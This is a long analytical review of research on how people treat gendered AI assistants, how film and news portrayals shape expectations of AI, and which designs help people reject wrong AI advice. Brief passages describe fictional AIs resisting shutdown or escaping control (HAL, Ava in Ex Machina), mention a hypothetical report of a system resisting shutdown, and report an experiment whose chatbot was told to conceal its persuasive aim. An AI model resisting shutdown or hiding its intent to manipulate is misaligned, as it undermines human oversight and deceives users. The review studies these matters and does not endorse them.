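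Labelling a partner "AI" seems to have made participants more willing to exploit it, whereas labelling a partner "female" seems mainly to have changed what they expected the partner to do. About 85% of all cooperators expected their partner to cooperate too. If that share was the same for human and AI partners, participants exploited roughly 26% of the humans and 35% of the AIs they expected to cooperate.

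Those expectations were also wrong, because every kind of partner cooperated half the time. Participants expected too much cooperation from partners labelled female and too little from those labelled male. This resembles overtrust, but it concerns a partner's goodwill rather than a system's accuracy.

The cover story may have encouraged the error. Bazazi and colleagues told participants that the bots had learned by watching humans play and by playing each other, and that each bot then identified with a gender based on that experience. A participant who believed this could reasonably take "female" as a clue to how the bot had learned to play. A company's choice of voice for an assistant carries no such information. The labels also changed from round to round, which drew attention to gender, and no participant played with the same partner twice.

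### Paying Johan and Johanna

*Human-Like and Male?*, a 2026 conference paper by Isabelle Cuber, Tarek Alakmeh and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 189 knowledge workers brainstormed workplace problems with AI assistants in a virtual-reality office, according to The Irish Times' *Female-looking AI agents were paid less than male ones in virtual office* (2026). The assistants were a text chatbot, a desk robot and two human-like figures called Johan and Johanna. Participants paid the assistants after the work was done, so they didn't have to guess what a partner would do.

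The AI assistants all ran on the same version of GPT-4. Johan wore jeans and a T-shirt and had a male voice, while Johanna wore a skirt and had a female one. After each task, participants divided up to four Swiss francs between themselves and the assistant. TechCentral.ie's *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay* reports that participants paid Johan an average of 2.96 francs and Johanna 2.54, and that both men and women paid Johanna less.

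The Irish Times puts the gap between Johan and Johanna at 10.25%. Johanna received about 14% less than Johan according to TechCentral.ie's figures, a difference equal to 10.5% of the four francs available. The Irish Times therefore probably expressed the gap as a share of the four francs rather than of the amount Johan received.

Spider's Web's *Wystarczyła kobieca twarz i imię. Ludzie przenieśli swoje uprzedzenia na maszyny* reports that participants rated the two assistants as about equally useful and trusted Johan slightly more, though not significantly. A questionnaire about trust would therefore not have revealed the difference in pay.

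In interviews afterwards, 30 of 34 participants said that an assistant's gender would not affect how much they trusted or rewarded it. According to TechCentral.ie, the researchers call this a "metacognitive blind spot", meaning that people endorse fairness without noticing that they act unfairly. That may be right, but it compares what 34 people said with what 189 people paid on average, so some interviewees may have paid both assistants the same. One interviewee insisted that appearance shouldn't matter, then realised that they had paid a more human-like assistant more.

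It isn't clear that gender caused the gap. Participants also rated Johan as more human-like than Johanna, although the two had scored similarly in a pilot study. Antena 3's *Discriminarea a ajuns și la inteligența artificială* reports that participants paid both human-like figures more than the chatbot and the robot, so Johanna may have received less because she seemed less human. The researchers could not separate the two explanations. They cite earlier research in which people saw women as less than fully human. If that happened here, the lower rating would itself be part of the bias.

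The study used only one figure of each gender, so the clothes or the particular voices could also have made the difference. The researchers also described the money as funding the AI's development, which made it more like a donation than a wage. In Siegel's museum study, where the money also went to research, men gave more often to the robot with a female voice. Together, the two results don't support a general rule that people are less generous to feminine machines.

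The payment and game results are also more consistent than they first seem. Participants cooperated more with female-labelled partners because they expected cooperation in return. Johanna's work was already finished when participants divided the money, so this expectation could not help her. That explains why she had no advantage, but not why she received less.

### When the machine denies the reward

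Apparent gender may also affect how people react to a machine that has power over them. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* reports an experiment in which teams of three worked under a human or AI manager presented as male, female or neither. The manager chose one member for a bonus. At first, participants showed no strong preference for any type of manager. After the bonus decision, winners rated their managers as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than losers did.

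People reacted more negatively when a female AI manager denied them the bonus, although the decision was identical, according to a summary of the research from Trinity College Dublin. As in the virtual office, people showed a bias once money was involved that they had not expressed in advance. A user who resents a feminine system's decisions may challenge them more often, but this helps only when the decisions are wrong. Here the resentment came from being denied the bonus, which is weak evidence that the manager had made a mistake.

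### Insults to voice assistants

National Geographic notes that most popular voice assistants were given feminine-sounding names and voices based on recordings of women. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, criticised this in a 2019 report called *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title was once the standard reply of Apple's Siri to a sexist insult. UNESCO warned that female-voiced assistants present women as obliging helpers, available on demand. Coy replies make this worse because they treat insults as flirtation and give users no reason to stop.

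By the time the report came out, Apple had replaced that reply with a flat statement that Siri did not know how to respond. Some companies also began to claim that their assistants had no gender. *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a 2021 analysis, checked such claims against the pronouns people used for the assistants and the assistants' own replies. Some companies seemed to be addressing the criticism, but some of the claims did not hold up. The replies left it unclear whether the assistants were human, so users tended to personify them and give them a gender.

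UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias*, an account of a research project funded by the British government, likewise reports that most users still saw commercial assistants as female despite the companies' efforts. Rewriting an assistant's replies is evidently easier than changing how people see it. The criticism may apply less to text chatbots, since people tend to see ChatGPT as male.

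Reliable figures on how often users abuse assistants are scarce. Briefly's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* repeats a claim from an essay by the academic Ramona Vijeyarasa, who cites a 2025 study in which up to 50% of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive. Because 50% is the top of a range, the typical rate could be far lower. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as abuse, since swearing at an assistant that has repeatedly misheard a request is different from sexual harassment.

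Even an accurate rate of abuse would not show that femininity attracts it, because people also swear at machines with no apparent gender, such as printers. To test for an effect of gender, researchers would need to randomly assign users a feminine, masculine or neutral voice for the same assistant and count the insults each voice receives. The British project to design assistants that attract less abuse depends on such comparisons. Without them, a company could change the voice without fixing the real cause, such as poor speech recognition.

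### Do the habits carry over to women?

The most serious objection to feminine assistants is that they affect how people treat women. Vijeyarasa argues that designing assistants to seem feminine makes women's subordination seem normal. Bazazi and colleagues also worry that discriminating against gendered AI could foster harmful habits, although they doubt that it is a major ethical problem in itself. In their experiment, people applied the same expectations to humans and machines with the same gender label, but this can't show that dealing with the machines strengthened those expectations.

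Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, tested one form of spillover directly. Participants played a game in which they could search for a valuable card themselves or let a virtual assistant search for them. The assistant was presented as male or female and was either good or bad at the task. They then chose a man or a woman to assist them in another block of the game.

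Yang and colleagues found only limited spillover, which mostly disadvantaged men. People who had used a bad male assistant were less likely to choose a man afterwards. This effect appeared mainly among female participants, and male participants showed no significant spillover of any kind.

The result shows that a machine's apparent gender can affect a later choice between people, at least in the next few minutes. But the participants were reacting to the assistant's poor performance. A short game without any insults can't test the usual claim that people who give orders to a feminine machine, or insult it, become ruder or more demanding towards women. A habit that takes years to form also would not show up in one session.

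*Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* used two online experiments, with 140 and 397 people, to examine whether male, female and ambiguous voices bring gender stereotypes to mind. But someone may think of a stereotype without treating anyone worse. To test whether an assistant's voice affects how its users treat women and men, researchers could give households assistants with different voices for several months and then compare the users' behavior in a task that seems unrelated.

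### Do people overrule feminine machines more often?

None of these experiments measured how often people rejected wrong advice from systems that differed only in apparent gender. How people treat a machine is a poor substitute for that measure, because a driver may insult a navigation system and still follow its wrong directions.

The first experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest, because in their card game there was a right answer about when to rely on the assistant. The cards were worth 10, 24 or 40 tokens, at ten cents a token. Participants who searched for themselves chose their own probability of success, *E*, and paid 25*E*² tokens for it. If they succeeded they could take the 40-token card, and otherwise they got 10, so their expected earnings were:

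40*E* + 10(1 − *E*) − 25*E*²

This reaches its maximum of 19 tokens at *E* = 0.6. An assistant searched for free, but it took the 24-token card when it succeeded and the 10-token card when it failed. With a success rate of *e*, it earned the participant an average of 10 + 14*e* tokens. The good assistant succeeded 80% of the time and earned an average of 21.2 tokens, while the bad one succeeded 60% of the time and earned 18.4. To maximize their average earnings, participants should always have used the good assistant and never the bad one.

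According to a study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, participants used a virtual assistant that was called Mary, called James or had no name. When the assistant was bad, they relied on it less if it was called James than if it was called Mary or had no name. They relied on Mary no more than on the nameless assistant, which suggests that the name James put people off rather than that the name Mary attracted them. Among bad human assistants, participants relied more on men than on women. When the virtual assistant was good, giving it a gender made participants use it less, which cost them money.

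Only female participants responded to the assistant's name. People treated the nameless assistant like Mary, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because they are used to female assistants. Using the bad assistant cost an average of only six cents a round, so participants had little reason to resist a slight preference. They also chose whether to use the assistant before the search, so the choice measured whether they handed over a task, not whether they noticed a particular mistake.

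*The Effect of Gender Stereotypes in Voice Commerce* (2023) reports an online shopping experiment in which participants chose a product and a voice assistant then suggested another. When a female assistant recommended a stereotypically female product, participants viewed the assistant more favourably and reconsidered their choice. Oversight also requires users to decide whether to keep their own choice when a machine suggests another, but a choice between products has no correct answer, so accepting the suggestion was not a failure of oversight.

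*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) studied assistants that made obvious errors, varying whether the voice was feminine, masculine or ambiguous and whether the assistant apologized or offered compensation. *Should Chatbots Have A Gender* describes similar research that recorded users' interruptions. Interruptions are hard to interpret, because a user who cuts an assistant off may be rude or may have spotted a mistake. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing interruptions of correct and incorrect answers. If people interrupted a feminine voice more often in both cases, they would be treating it with less respect without checking it any better.

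## How do film and news portrayals relate to what people expect of machines?

Many people know robots from films long before they meet one, so they may already have expectations when they first use a machine. In most surveys, keen viewers of science fiction see AI and robots more favourably than other people do, although critics commonly assume that frightening films make people fear AI. The surveys can't show whether films cause this difference, and the few experiments on films' effects measured attitudes rather than how people treat a system they are using.

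### Form, gender and loss of control in film

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) examined 134 popular science fiction films and series and found 108 different robots. The total includes computers without a body, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but 74 of the 108 were still humanoid. About half of the robots were male only, and none of those that worked as assistants in space was female.

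Of the 74 humanoids in the films, 68 could interact with people at an almost human level. Real robots in 2021 were far less capable, and Saffari and colleagues suspect that films have led the public to expect this ability from them. They acknowledge that a survey of films can't test this idea. Language models have since made fluent conversation with a machine ordinary, so the expectation is now less unrealistic.

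Film robots betray their owners less often than their reputation suggests. Of the 59 that played a servant or assistant, 49 stayed loyal. But Saffari and colleagues put robots that abandon their service during the story, about 15% of the total, in a separate category called "freedmen". If the 59 exclude these robots, the high rate of loyalty is partly a result of the sorting. The sample is also almost entirely English-language films, and the researchers regret that it lacks Japanese animation.

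The people who build AI in films are nearly all men. Cave, Dihal and colleagues, in *Who Makes AI?*, found 142 films featuring AI, released between 1920 and 2020, among 1,413 popular or influential films. They counted 116 AI scientists and engineers in 86 of these films. The count includes some companies, which they classified by the leader's gender. Only nine of the 116 (8%) were female, including an alien and an emoji. Of the 38 characters portrayed as geniuses, 37 were male. Women make up about 22% of the real AI workforce, so the films exaggerate an existing imbalance.

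Cave and colleagues worry mainly that such portrayals put women off careers in AI. They also found that in 19 of the 86 films, a man creates a human-like AI to fulfil a personal desire, such as replacing someone he has lost or having an ideal lover. In these films, the machine's form and gender reflect what its maker wants.

*Ex Machina* (2014) links this pattern to a loss of control. Nathan, the head of a technology company, builds female robots in an isolated house and uses them for sex. He brings in an employee, Caleb, to judge whether the latest one, Ava, has a mind. Ava, who has a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, wins Caleb's sympathy, escapes with his help and leaves him locked inside. Caleb fails as an assessor because he is attracted to her. Experiments offer little support for this as a general rule, since people find male and female machines about equally persuasive overall.

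A machine in a film can escape control without a human body. HAL has only camera lenses and a calm male voice. When HAL wrongly reports a fault in the spacecraft, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips and kills most of the crew. The survivor shuts HAL down while it pleads with him and sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly. Bartneck's shutdown experiment took its title from that song.

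In *Her* (2013), Samantha is an operating system with a female voice and no body. Theodore, its user, falls in love with it, but it develops beyond human company and leaves him. Samantha never attacks anyone, but Theodore has no say in what it becomes. The machines in the three films take different forms, but in each film the danger or loss comes mainly from what the machine wants and much less from its errors.

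### Pictures in the news

Software has no appearance, so editors have to decide how to illustrate an article about it. Critics complain that editors too often choose pictures of humanoid robots, which may lead readers to expect human-like intelligence and to forget that people are responsible for AI systems.

Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues tested this complaint in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, using 818 images from six German national newspapers and magazines. The images came from 589 articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or subtitle, published either in 2019 or in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Trained coders recorded the objects in each image.

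| Share of all objects | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

People were by far the most common objects in both periods. They were usually the subjects of the article, such as scientists, managers or artists. Men made up 50% of them in 2019 and 62% in 2022/23, much smaller shares than among the AI scientists in films.

An image could contain several objects, so the table understates how many images had robots. The coders recorded about 35 robots in the 150 images from 2019 and 67 in the 668 later ones, so up to 23% of the earlier images and 10% of the later ones showed a robot. Because coverage of AI grew so much, regular readers may have seen more robots than before, even though each image was less likely to include one.

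Robots were also more prominent among the objects that represented AI itself. These objects made up 37% of the total in 2019 and 23% in 2022/23, so robots accounted for roughly 43% and 30% of them, respectively. Nearly all of the 2022/23 robots (97%) were human-like. The critics are therefore wrong about the typical picture in these newspapers but partly right about pictures of the technology.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found few clear mismatches between pictures and text. In 2022/23, only 8% of articles about generative AI had a picture of a robot. Robots most often accompanied articles on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues consider this pairing largely suitable because roboticists use the method, but developers also use it to train language models, so some of the pictures may have suited their articles less well.

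Studies of other outlets have mixed results. Zhai and colleagues (2024) used automated analysis to study news articles from the website AI Topics and found that robots were the most common type of image and that their share grew between 2015 and 2019. But in a 2019 comparison, Kong found people in 72% of the AI images in The New York Times and 85% of those in China Daily. The German study covered only quality newspapers and magazines, so it can't show what readers of tabloids or technology websites see.

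### How portrayals might shape beliefs

Counting robots in films and newspapers shows what audiences could see, but not what they come to believe. Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed in the 1970s for television as a whole, holds that the more people watch, the more they think the real world resembles the one on screen. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres, since fans of crime dramas and fans of science fiction see different worlds on screen.

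In this theory, the effect comes from the messages that many programmes share, and no single programme matters much. Frequent viewers should be more wary of AI if science fiction usually shows machines turning on people, and more relaxed if it usually shows loyal and capable assistants.

Narrative transportation is mental and emotional absorption in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that absorbed readers or viewers are more easily persuaded, partly because they are less inclined to argue with what the story implies. If so, a single gripping film could change someone's beliefs more than many hours of half-watched television. This is compatible with the theory that repeated viewing shapes beliefs, because repeated viewing may have its effect partly through absorption.

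People may still want a technology after seeing a frightening story about it. David Kirby (2009) argues that films can work like prototypes, making an invention seem possible and desirable by showing it in use before it exists. One of his examples is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), which presented virtual reality as a source of horror but created enthusiasm for developing it. If Kirby is right, viewers may remember a machine's abilities more clearly than what went wrong in the story.

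### What the surveys found

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 films about robots they had seen. Participants also completed the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, a standard questionnaire with items on topics such as talking to a robot or depending on robots too much. The more of the films people had seen, whether those films portrayed robots well or badly, the less negative their attitudes were (*r* = −0.28). The number of films seen accounted for only about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

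Riek and colleagues also report that three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were each associated with more positive attitudes, while none of the films with threatening robots had a significant effect. They say they corrected these results for multiple testing, but the published figures match uncorrected ones. A strict correction for 12 films would leave none of the three results significant, so the evidence for the overall link is stronger than the evidence for particular films.

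The sample may also have over-represented people who like robots. Of the 287 participants, 132 filled in the questionnaire at a London film event, just before entering a room where Riek was exhibiting a robot that mimicked people's faces.

In March 2020, researchers including Paul Brewer and David Wilson surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,900 American adults. According to the University of Delaware, 67% of those who often watched science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. The frequent viewers were also more likely to think that AI would do society more good than harm. Brewer found this surprising because science fiction often portrays AI negatively.

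Brewer and colleagues (2022) linked science fiction viewing to support for AI. Nader and colleagues (2022) also found that such viewing predicted attitudes towards AI, and described the public's understanding of the technology as "patchy".

Young and Carpenter (2018) found the opposite pattern in a study of "killer robots", meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. People who watched more science fiction had more reservations about developments in robotics. The results may differ because the studies asked about different things, since someone can support AI research and still oppose autonomous weapons. Films such as *The Terminator* are also much more relevant to autonomous weapons than to AI research in general.

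A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults asked about mind uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable), two technologies that do not yet exist. Participants rated how often they watched science fiction on a four-step scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale, and 0.16 points more for terraforming. These estimates control for age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and total viewing.

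The survey also asked viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in science fiction. Immersion statistically accounted for 0.15 of the 0.16 points for terraforming, as narrative transportation theory would predict, but only 0.03 of the 0.31 for mind uploading. People who rarely watched science fiction automatically scored zero for immersion, so some of its apparent effect may reflect the difference between viewers and non-viewers.

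### Why the surveys can't settle the cause

Riek and colleagues note that their own results may reflect who chooses to watch films about technology, since people who already like technology are more likely to do so. This could produce a link between viewing and attitudes even if no film changed anyone's mind.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 85% of technology enthusiasts and 45% of other people favour developing AI, whatever they watch. Suppose also that enthusiasts make up 55% of frequent science fiction viewers but only 25% of non-viewers. Support for AI would then be:

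- Frequent viewers: 0.55 × 85% + 0.45 × 45% = 67%
- Non-viewers: 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 45% = 55%

These figures match the 2020 survey exactly, even though the films in the example have no effect. The same survey found that 63% of people who used voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, compared with 51% of those who did not. This gap is also 12 percentage points, and it is equally unclear whether using an assistant makes people like AI or liking AI makes people more willing to use one.

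Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people with a similar interest in technology. The 2024 survey partly did this by accounting for how closely people followed science and technology news, and the link with science fiction viewing remained. But following the news is an imperfect measure of interest, and it predicted support for both technologies more strongly than science fiction viewing did (0.42 and 0.41 points for each step on a four-step scale). We would expect this if a general interest in technology explained much of the pattern, although news coverage could also have its own effect.

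The same caution applies to Young and Carpenter's result. People who already worry about dangerous machines may be drawn to films about them, so the link between watching these films and having reservations doesn't show that the films caused the reservations.

### Calling the same robots real or fictional

Randomly assigning what people see removes the effect of their own viewing choices. In *Attitudes toward robots*, Naneva (2021) showed participants a six-minute video of robots from a real European research project doing the shopping and other daily tasks for elderly people. Some participants first read that the video came from a documentary about existing robots, while others read that it came from a short science fiction film made with remote-controlled props.

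People did not readily believe the labels. In two pilot studies, one of which used this video, participants found the robots and events equally realistic whichever label they read. One participant pointed out that a supposedly real robot from the film *Robot & Frank* was obviously an actor in a suit. Naneva then changed the instructions and had some success in a third pilot.

The main experiment used seven measures of attitude. The table shows the advantage of the "real" label in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages. A positive figure means people were more favourable when they thought the robots were real.

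| Measure | Advantage of "real" | Significant after correction |
|---|---:|---|
| Attitude to using these robots | 0.61 | Yes |
| Expected enjoyment of these robots | 0.42 | No |
| Less anxiety about these robots | 0.18 | No |
| Attitude to interacting with robots | 0.54 | Yes |
| Attitude to robots' influence on society | 0.39 | No |
| Attitude to emotions in dealing with robots | 0.49 | Yes |
| Automatic associations with robots | 0.09 | No |

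All seven differences favour the "real" label, and the three significant ones are moderate in size. Because the video was identical, the robots' looks and behaviour can't explain the result. The label also changed attitudes towards robots in general, which suggests that people's views of robots depend partly on which examples they have just seen and how real they believe those examples are.

However, Naneva excluded 94 of the 230 people who completed the study, leaving 136. Of those excluded, 70 had spent less than 18 seconds on the page with the label. Naneva set this limit after collecting the data because her original rule didn't suit the wide range of times. Leaving out people who didn't read the label is reasonable, but choosing the limit afterwards makes the result less certain. The sample was also less than half of the 300 people Naneva had planned for.

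The experiment also can't show whether the fiction label made attitudes worse or the reality label made them better, because every participant read one of the two. The fictional version also presented the robots as remote-controlled props, and people might reasonably be less keen to use a robot that can't do anything by itself, whatever they think of science fiction.

In a second experiment, Naneva showed people pictures of either fictional robots, such as C-3PO from *Star Wars*, or real ones, such as Honda's Asimo, as part of an apparently unrelated task. Those who saw real robots had more positive automatic associations with robots, but the two groups' questionnaire answers did not differ. The first experiment had found an effect on questionnaire answers but none on automatic associations. The effect favoured real robots both times, but because it appeared on different measures, the results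 only weakly support any particular explanation.

Fiction can also make a real robot more acceptable. In a 2015 field experiment, Martina Mara and Markus Appel found that a science fiction story made a human-like android seem less eerie, though people who find a robot less eerie don't necessarily trust it more. This is consistent with Naneva's results, since Mara and Appel tested whether a story could prepare people for a robot, while Naneva tested whether people preferred robots they believed to be real.

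### How long does the effect of a film last?

Naneva measured attitudes in the same session as the video, so her experiments can't show whether the effects lasted. Dorfling (2020), in *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, looked at how viewers responded to *I, Robot*, in which a central AI tries to take over a city, and *Chappie*, about a police robot that becomes conscious. The films affected viewers' attitudes immediately afterwards, but only briefly, and had little influence on what viewers feared or expected from AI. Viewers mainly used the films to picture abstract ideas they had picked up elsewhere.

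This is a single master's thesis on two films, so it can't establish how long such effects usually last. A short-lived effect also doesn't count against cultivation theory, which concerns years of repeated exposure. Even if each film has only a brief influence, regular viewers might watch such films often enough to maintain the attitude. Testing this would require researchers to control what people watch for months, which may be why most of the evidence comes from surveys.

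### What people can imagine and what they expect

Films may affect which futures people can picture more than which ones they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, examined this difference by interviewing 60 students in Budapest who were not studying technical subjects, 30 before ChatGPT's release and another 30 two to three years later. The students described the worst and best futures with AI they could imagine and, separately, what they thought would happen.

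Participants easily imagined bad futures. Many mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*, and about a third used a title as shorthand for an entire scenario. Their descriptions of good futures were usually brief and vague, and often amounted to robots doing the housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and think it may make it harder for the public to discuss what AI should be for, because people have few stories about a good outcome.

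Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Some knew the stories only from jokes and conversations. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it. Surveys that count the films people have seen would miss this kind of exposure. If non-viewers also know the plots, comparing them with viewers will understate any effect the films have.

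Few of the students expected the future to look like a film. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most thought it exaggerated real problems. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the films' negativity by becoming more positive about AI. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of theoretical and empirical research, also concludes that the effect of such portrayals on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

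The interviews show that students used films to talk about AI, but they don't show that the students' views came from the films. Someone who says "like the Matrix" may be using a convenient name for a worry that came from the news or friends, much as Dorfling's viewers did. Asking people to imagine a very bad future also encourages dramatic answers.

In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience with ChatGPT and similar tools. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The two groups were different people, and news coverage had also changed, so personal use may not be the whole explanation. Still, the surveys by Riek and the University of Delaware took place before ChatGPT, when fewer people had any experience of AI to compare with the films, so the link they found may be different today.

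Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss genuine concerns about AI because those concerns sound like a film plot. This would matter for oversight, since someone who hears that a system resisted shutdown might think of HAL and assume the report is exaggerated. Vicsek and Pinter draw this possibility from their interviews and did not test it.

### From attitudes to supervising a machine

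None of this research measured whether people who watch more science fiction are better or worse at supervising an AI system. The closest evidence concerns how people judge a machine's work. The University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms* (2018) describes two studies by Frank Waddell. In the first, 129 people read the same short article about an election poll, credited to either "Kelly Richards, Reporter" or "Automated Insights, Robot Reporter". They rated it less credible, less newsworthy and lower in quality when it was credited to the robot.

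In the second study, Waddell also asked the 182 participants about their exposure to robots in popular culture. Those with more exposure rated the robot reporter more favourably. Waddell measured this exposure rather than assigning it, so the result, like those of the surveys, cannot show that exposure caused the difference. Waddell also did not test in either study whether readers could find mistakes in the article. A reader who trusts a robot reporter more might check its facts less, or might just lack a prejudice against it.

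Waddell suggests that readers may expect automated news to be free of errors and then feel let down. This is hard to reconcile with the first study, because the article was the same whoever had supposedly written it. The second study suggests a simpler explanation, that the robot seemed less human and therefore less suited to a job readers associate with people.

Another reason general attitudes are a poor guide to supervision is that people answering questions about "robots" may not be thinking of any machine they could use. Naneva asked the 136 participants in her first experiment whether they had particular robots or experiences in mind when answering questions about robots in general. Only 39 said they did, and 19 of those mentioned fictional robots.

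Seeing many capable, loyal robots in films might encourage overtrust, while remembering HAL might make a user more suspicious. But general suspicion would not necessarily improve oversight. Users would accept fewer errors but also reject more right answers, the reverse of the friendlier face's effect in the first section's example. To improve both results, a film would have to help people tell bad advice from good. Stories about machines that deliberately turn on their users may teach little about this, because a system with no hostile intentions can still give wrong advice.

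## Which designs and rules help people keep a check on AI?

A design helps people oversee AI if it leads them to reject more of the AI's wrong advice without also rejecting more of its right advice. Researchers have tried to help people reject wrong advice by showing them how uncertain a system is, or by making them think for themselves before they accept its answer, with mixed results. When researchers have changed how humanlike a system is, they have mostly judged the change by how human the system then seems. Lawmakers rely heavily on telling people that they are dealing with a machine, but this made almost no difference in a recent experiment on persuasion.

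### Matching human likeness to ability

*Humanizing Machines* (2025) proposes that designers make a system seem only as human as its abilities justify. A realistic avatar can make a competent system easier to use and more trusted. But when the avatar suggests social intelligence or depth of thought that the system lacks, users punish its errors severely. The paper also proposes that designers consider what is at stake and what local users expect, so a chatbot that checks drug doses might need a plainer manner than one that recommends films.

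This is an argument, not an experimental result. The closest test is Carter's submarine experiment, in which a voice that rose in pitch on wrong answers helped students decide when to accept advice, while a human-like face did not. A fixed face or name can't change with each answer, so even an appearance that suits a system's average ability doesn't help people find its mistakes.

### Removing human-like cues from text

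Designers could also make a chatbot's language less human. For *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to rewrite language models' replies to seem less human, and combined the edits with proposals from earlier research. Common ideas included removing "I", stating that the system is an AI, and avoiding verbs such as "think".

Making AI replies seem less human takes more than deleting a few pronouns. At least one participant saw human-like behaviour in about 80% of the 700 replies. Participants saw signs of feelings or opinions in 46% of them, social skills in 42% and a sense of self in 38%. Some participants found long answers human-like because the answers seemed to consider many aspects of a question. Removing that thoroughness could make the answers less useful.

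Of 11 earlier papers that proposed edits to a system's output, only five tested whether the edits made it seem less human. Cheng and colleagues collected possible edits but did not test whether those edits lead people to reject more wrong advice.

Their participants also took expressions of uncertainty as signs of a mind, whether the reply said "maybe" or gave a confidence of 100%. A designer who removes every human-like cue would therefore remove warnings that an answer may be wrong. Keeping those warnings makes more sense for oversight, even though they make the system seem slightly more human.

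### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a label makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. They instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants gave their opinion before and after the chat.

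One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---:|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

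The label alone had no meaningful effect, and the experiment ruled out a difference larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw only the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned almost nothing new from it, because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

Showing the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence. People who saw them also mentally argued against the chatbot more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't say which mattered most.

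This is promising for resistance to manipulation, but it doesn't show better oversight, because the experiment measured opinions on policies and did not test whether people rejected false claims more often than true ones. The remedy also depends on companies disclosing their instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do even less for people who are attached to it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that some users of the companion app Replika consider it a friend while knowing that it isn't human. Their attachment doesn't come from a mistake that a label could correct.

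### Showing uncertainty

A system's wording can greatly change how much people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between doubt and certainty is too large to be chance. As with the voice in the submarine experiment, this effect is useful only if the system expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong.

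*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which 400 people received advice from a language model, some of it wrong, on law-school admission test questions and numerical estimates. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Some of these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. Participants probably became more doubtful of right answers too.

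### Making people think before they accept

The two-step procedure that researchers use to measure reliance on AI can also reduce overreliance. It is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt people so that they don't accept a machine's answer automatically. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a Harvard experiment in which such designs improved people's performance when a simulated AI was wrong.

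The analysis included 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. The AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows which ingredient people chose to replace when the AI was wrong.

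| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

This is direct evidence that a design can help people overrule wrong advice. But bad advice cut the share of right choices by 41 percentage points compared with people who answered the same questions without AI, and the forcing designs recovered only 19 of those points. The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a simple delay.

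The designs also seem to have made people reject some good advice. Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing design and 56% without one. If a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, accuracy when the AI was right must have been about 67% with a forcing design and 72% without. These last two figures are rough estimates from published averages.

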